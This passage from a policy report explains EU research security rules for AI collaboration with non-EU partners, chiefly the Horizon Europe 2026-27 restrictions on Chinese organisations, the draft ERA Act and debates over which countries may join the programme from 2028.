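The Commission suggested in a call for evidence that the ERA Act might cover research security, and Zaharieva later promised that it would. But the Commission's *ERA Act* web page, updated after the public consultation closed in January 2026, listed the planned law's aims as investment, coordination, working conditions for researchers and fundamental values, and did not name research security.

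The European Parliament was preparing its own position at the same time. Eszter Lakos, a member of the centre-right European People's Party group, presented a draft to the research and industry committee in December 2025. Science|Business reported that Lakos emphasised competitiveness. On 10 March 2026, the full Parliament adopted its resolution in favour of a regulation. The resolution could influence the Commission but not bind it.

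The proposal of 2 December 2026 aims to let researchers, knowledge and technology move freely within the EU, which Mugur describes as a "fifth freedom" alongside those for people, goods, capital and services. The Commission also wants to attract more researchers from abroad, including the United States, according to News.at's *EU will mehr ausländische Talente anlocken* (2026). Both aims make consistent safeguards more important, because an institution with weak safeguards can expose knowledge that others protect.

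It is not yet clear what research security duties, if any, the proposal contains. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a short summary by an alliance of life science institutes, mentions safeguards for scientific freedom, a strategic agenda and multi-year national research plans. It does not mention research security, but a summary this short could easily have left it out.

The provisions on academic freedom would affect security decisions in any case. Maassen and Palmowski explain that governments could restrict universities' autonomy only where the public interest required it, and could not require political or ideological approval for research questions. Universities could not use their autonomy to undermine their academics' freedom. Managers could still start or end lines of research, but academics would need to have a meaningful say in the procedures.

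If these provisions become law, a government that ordered a university to drop the smoke project would probably have to show why the public interest required it. National security would be an obvious reason, but general dislike of the partner's country might not be enough. Researchers would also be free to choose how and when to publish, subject to lawful agreements with their funders. A funder that wanted the laboratory to keep its model weights private would therefore be wise to include that in the grant agreement before the work began.

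## What the rules mean for AI research with partners outside the EU

The EU may refuse to fund a project even after a university has carefully assessed a foreign partner and decided to go ahead. The Commission decides who can take part in projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and has set binding limits on participation. Apart from those on Russia and Belarus, the strictest limits concern China.

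The usual formula for the balance is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft law for the 2028–2034 programme, applies it to research data and other results, which researchers should share unless they have good reason not to. EU officials also use the formula for international cooperation. The current funding rules apply it by degree, so some foreign organisations join as full partners with EU money, some join at their own expense, and some cannot join at all.

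### Which AI projects are closed to whom

The Commission adopted the Horizon Europe work programme for 2026 and 2027 on 11 December 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission’s 2026-2027 work programme simplifies participation and funding procedures* (2025) put the planned investment at more than €14 billion and listed advances in AI among the priorities. AI research falls mainly under the programme's Digital, Industry and Space part (European Commission, *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Digital, Industry and Space*, 2025).

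The conditions for taking part are in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026), and they depend heavily on the type of project. A research and innovation action aims to produce new knowledge or to explore whether a technology is feasible. An innovation action is closer to the market and may involve prototypes, pilots or large-scale testing. For AI projects in the digital part, the general rules work out like this:

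| Partner | Research and innovation action | Innovation action |
|---|---|---|
| University or company in China | Cannot take part, unless the call says otherwise | Cannot take part |
| Company in the EU under Chinese control | Can take part, unless the call restricts control | Cannot take part if the call says so |
| British or Swiss university | Full partner with EU funding, unless the call limits countries | The same |
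| American university | Normally joins without EU funding, unless the call limits countries | The same |

The Commission closed innovation projects to organisations in China in 2023 and extended the ban to most research projects from 2026, according to Science|Business' *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026). The ban covers every role, including subcontractors and outsiders who contribute data or equipment for free, but the Commission can grant exceptions case by case.

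Research actions remain open to Chinese partners in listed parts of the programme, such as climate science, biodiversity, food systems and cultural heritage. One of the open areas has "digital solutions" in its title. Eligibility therefore depends on which part of the programme funds the project, and only loosely on the technology. A Chinese university could in principle help train a model that maps soil erosion from satellite images, but it could not join a theoretical project on why image classifiers make mistakes if the digital part of the programme funded it. The erosion model is arguably the closer of the two to military reconnaissance.

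Chinese universities supervised by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology cannot join any project in the work programme. The Commission's reasons include China's strategy of merging civil and military research. Science|Business (2025) reported that the draft programme would exclude the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group that includes Beihang University in Beijing.

### The legal ground

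The bans on organisations in China rest on Article 22(6) of the 2021 Horizon Europe regulation, which allows the Commission to add conditions for particular policy reasons. Article 22(5), which covers security and strategic interests, allows a call to admit only organisations from the EU, or from the EU and certain named countries. In exceptional cases, a call can also exclude organisations inside the EU that are controlled by someone from a non-eligible country.

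The European Commission used Article 22(5) for innovation actions in the ten critical technology areas. Because AI and robotics are among these areas, a robotics start-up in Munich with a Chinese owner could now lose access to a grant if the call includes the restriction.

Britain and Switzerland are associated countries, so they pay into Horizon Europe and their researchers can receive its grants. The main general exception is that British companies cannot get equity investment from the European Innovation Council's fund. But individual calls can exclude associated countries. University groups said in a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026) that British researchers had access to the vast majority of calls, but not to most quantum calls in 2024 or most space calls in 2026–27.

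The United States is not associated, and it is not on the list of low- and middle-income countries whose organisations can get funding. An American university therefore normally joins as an "associated partner", which does the work but does not sign the grant agreement or claim costs. The university can receive EU money if the call provides for it or the funder considers its participation essential. The European subsidiary of an American AI company can get funding more easily, because it counts as an EU organisation unless the call restricts foreign control.

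### An application from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory whose smoke project develops drone software for fire brigades applies with a Chinese university for a research and innovation action in the digital part of the work programme. The call is invented, but it follows the work programme's rules.

The laboratory first needs a consortium of at least three independent organisations from different countries. One must be in a member state, and the other two can be in member states or associated countries. A consortium of the laboratory, a Spanish software firm and a British university would qualify.

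The Chinese university cannot be a fourth member or take part without payment. The ban also covers contributions in kind, so the university could not give the consortium its drone footage for free. Without an exception, an application that includes the university is ineligible, so the evaluators would not consider how well the laboratory has separated its data or whether its contract forbids military use.

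The laboratory might then turn to an American university with similar footage. The university could join the project but would probably have to pay its own staff. The project would have to focus only on civil applications. If it involved sensitive information, it would go through a security appraisal before the Commission released any money.

Two years later the consortium applies for an innovation action to test the software with fire brigades. By then a Chinese company has bought the Spanish firm. If the call contains the restriction on Chinese control, the firm has to leave the consortium, even though it wrote much of the code and its new owner may already have a copy.

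The laboratory can still work with the Chinese university using other funding, subject to export control law, national rules and its own university's appraisal.

### Naming China in a country-agnostic policy

The work programme names China in its rule, although governments had asked in 2024 for country-agnostic policies. The European Commission explained at length why it was restricting China, but it did not publish a test that applies to every country or compare China with others. Such a test could in theory have reconciled the rule with the governments' request, since applying the same criteria to every country may still lead to restrictions on only one.

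Its explanation also fits some of the restrictions better than others. The Commission wrote that its talks with China on fair conditions for cooperation had progressed mainly on research and not on innovation. That is a reason to close innovation projects but hardly research projects, so the ban on research has to rest on the Commission's other argument, that Chinese laws and industrial strategies encourage the unwanted transfer of intellectual property.

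There is still a good case for naming countries. Where a state merges civil and military research, a detailed check on an individual partner may make a risky partner look safe. Naming countries is also clearer for applicants, who know whether a restriction applies before they write a proposal of up to 40 pages. A small university without security experts does not have to work out how a foreign ministry controls its laboratories.

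Some AI researchers want governments to name more high-risk foreign partners, at least institutions. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, asked the government for regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*.

One argument against naming countries is that it can stigmatise their nationals. The ban applies to organisations in China, so a Chinese computer scientist employed in Lisbon can still work on an EU project, but colleagues may start to see her as a risk. A writer in QS Insights, a higher education magazine, shared the Commission's worry about discrimination and added that cutting ties with countries that are far more scientifically advanced means losing access to the latest technology.

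Strict rules can also push a hostile actor towards a more permissive collaborator, which Wonkhe's *Are we reducing research security risk, or just shifting it around?* calls the waterbed effect. The article is about differences between national systems, and cites research managers from several European countries who complained of duplication and confusion, but the effect applies to the funding rules too. A Chinese company that cannot join an AI research project directly may be able to join through a subsidiary in the EU, because the restriction on control covers only innovation actions.

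The Commission's warning about overlooking threats from other countries applies here too. Iran and North Korea are on the list of low- and middle-income countries whose organisations can get EU funding. Sanctions would rule out many Iranian and North Korean institutions, but the work programme has no general ban on either country like the one on China.

The rule on telecommunications suppliers could serve as a model for a compromise. In projects on future European communication networks, the European Commission excludes companies assessed as high-risk. The criteria include state ownership, close links to a foreign government, the laws of the home country and security practices along the supply chain. A company from any non-associated country could fail this assessment, so the rule is closer to the country-agnostic principle, and applicants still get a clear answer. However, someone has to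 keep such lists up to date, and an army can work through a university that is not yet listed.

A ban on a whole country is easier to defend for projects close to the market, because the results are valuable and the partner could use them soon. It is much harder to defend for early AI research that the team intends to publish in full. For that research, excluding only institutions with military ties would remove much of the risk while allowing more collaboration.

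### The cooperation that continues

Horizon Europe funds only part of Europe's AI cooperation with the rest of the world. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues published *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* in November 2026 with CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. The study maps the partnerships that EU institutions, governments, companies and research institutes have with twelve countries: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Taiwan, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel.

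Health and life sciences are the largest area of research cooperation, ahead of telecommunications and manufacturing. Foreign companies are increasingly opening AI laboratories at European universities, and European companies have opened some in Asia and North America. The EU has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada that cover AI. Its trade and technology council with the United States is no longer active, but in April 2026 the Commission said it was discussing a new dialogue with Washington.

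Cooperation with China is mostly commercial. China is the main partner for AI in cars, and some German manufacturers develop AI for their Chinese models in joint ventures there. Huawei runs the largest non-American training programme for AI skills in Europe. The EU's funding rules affect little of this because companies pay for it themselves.

Blablová and colleagues also found that European research programmes and suppliers were involved in systems in China and Israel that may be linked to surveillance or military use. Israel is an associated country, so its universities can receive EU grants for AI research, while Chinese universities cannot join the digital part of the funding programme even without receiving money. For Israel, the remaining safeguards against such uses are ethics reviews and the European partner's judgement.

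Europe depends most on the United States, which supplies most of the computing power and models that European businesses use. In June 2026 the US government withdrew access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Research security policy mainly addresses knowledge leaving Europe, and it does much less to help a laboratory whose experiments stop because a foreign government has cut off access to a model.

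A map of partnerships shows who works with whom and on what. Because it does not compare the periods before and after the restrictions, it cannot show whether they slowed the growth of cooperation.

The EU and China have also renewed an agreement to fund joint research on food, agriculture, climate change and biodiversity until 2027, as Dang (2026) reported in July in *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions*. Dang's source, a Chinese outlet affiliated with the Communist Party's newspaper, did not say when the two sides had signed. The account is plausible because these are largely the fields that the work programme leaves open to Chinese partners. AI is not one of these fields, although a project on crop diseases could well use it.

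### Evidence on the effects

Counts of joint publications cannot yet show much about how the 2026 ban affects AI research with China. The ban applies to new calls, and the projects selected under them will publish few papers before 2027. If the number of AI papers with both European and Chinese authors fell before 2026, the cause might be the earlier ban on innovation projects, the pandemic, American controls on AI chips or general caution. Researchers may also have withdrawn early because they expected the rules to tighten.

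The Commission's limits make a better study possible because they differ by field. Chinese partners are barred from AI research projects in the digital part of Horizon but can join many climate projects. If joint papers fell in AI but not in climate science, and fell most among European groups that used to depend on Horizon money, the funding rules would be a likely cause, although political tension over AI could produce a similar pattern.

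Surveys and interviews can show sooner how researchers react. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* described a University of Manchester report in which academics criticised the heightened measures. This evidence is British, as the project behind the report, the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration*, investigates how academics in the United Kingdom perceive and respond to security risks. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, funds the project.

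Such a study can show why academics say they have avoided a partner, but not how many projects were lost or whether the same people would have gone ahead under different rules. British academics also deal with British laws and advice, so the results may not hold in Germany or Spain. The results are still relevant to the EU because many of these academics take part in Horizon projects.

The policy is meant to stop some projects, so less collaboration is not always a bad result. It does harm when researchers give up harmless projects out of fear or because of the paperwork. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues instead that warnings about threats to universities are not getting through. It quotes an earlier finding that there is "little incentive for academia to consider national security concerns". Both complaints may be justified, since careful researchers may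 be dropping safe projects while careless ones carry on with risky work. A count of collaborations would not show whether the projects dropped were safe or risky.

### Who may join from 2028

The dispute over the next programme is mostly about friendly countries. The European Commission proposed associating a country outside Europe's immediate circle only if it has good scientific capacity, an open market economy with democratic institutions, and policies that improve its citizens' well-being. The EU would then assess the risks, including those to research security, and could exclude the country from parts of the programme.

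Such exclusions do not apply to members of the European Economic Area, such as Norway, or to candidates and potential candidates for EU membership. Britain and Switzerland belong to neither group. Türkiye is a candidate, so on paper a Turkish AI laboratory would have better protection than a British or Swiss one.

Two other proposals could affect partners outside the EU. One is "EU preference", which could favour organisations, facilities and activities in the member states in strategic areas. The other would slightly change the consortium rule. At present, one partner from a member state is enough if the other two come from associated countries. The Commission wants at least two partners from different member states, so a French, a British and a Swiss university could no longer apply together without a partner from a second member state.

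In June 2026 the Russell Group and German U15, which represent leading British and German research universities, called for the programme to be open to all "trusted partners". According to Times Higher Education, they want Britain and Switzerland to have full access to calls, to keep their observer role in the collaborative research part, and not to be disadvantaged by EU preference. They argued that joint work in fields from space to biotechnology makes Europe more competitive and resilient.

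In May, Hackett, Asselin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Joint Letter on the Future of Horizon Europe*, on behalf of university groups in Britain, Canada, Switzerland and New Zealand, that long-standing and trusted partnerships become more important as geopolitical competition grows. They asked for access to the next Horizon programme from "day one", according to Times Higher Education's *Give us ‘day one’ access to next Horizon, non-EU universities urge*. Delay matters because, under the current rules, organisations in a country whose association is not yet final can apply as full partners but may have to become unfunded ones when the grant agreement is signed, as UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* explains.

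These groups stand to gain funding, but universities inside the EU want much the same. A joint statement summarised by ERA Portal Austria (2026) called for the swift association of close partners, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

In its June 2026 position, the Council of the European Union called for the EU to deepen collaboration with "trusted like-minded countries". It also wants the Commission to specify any restrictions on foreign partners in the work programmes, and applicants to submit a security self-assessment where appropriate. The position that Parliament's research committee adopted in November also recognises trusted partners. Universities welcomed this in the European University Association's *European Parliament committee votes for an ambitious, independent and research-driven Horizon Europe*.

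A list of trusted countries would conflict with the country-agnostic principle as much as a list of distrusted ones would. It could be useful if it only decided who gets funding, but less so if universities took it as a reason to skip the risk appraisal.

The Commission also proposed to stop distinguishing between research and innovation actions. The current rules on China depend on that distinction, and so does the restriction on Chinese-controlled companies in AI. If the proposal becomes law, the Commission will need another way to decide which AI projects are close enough to the market to justify the stricter limits. It could use technology readiness levels, but they fit AI poorly because a team can turn a laboratory model into a working product within weeks.
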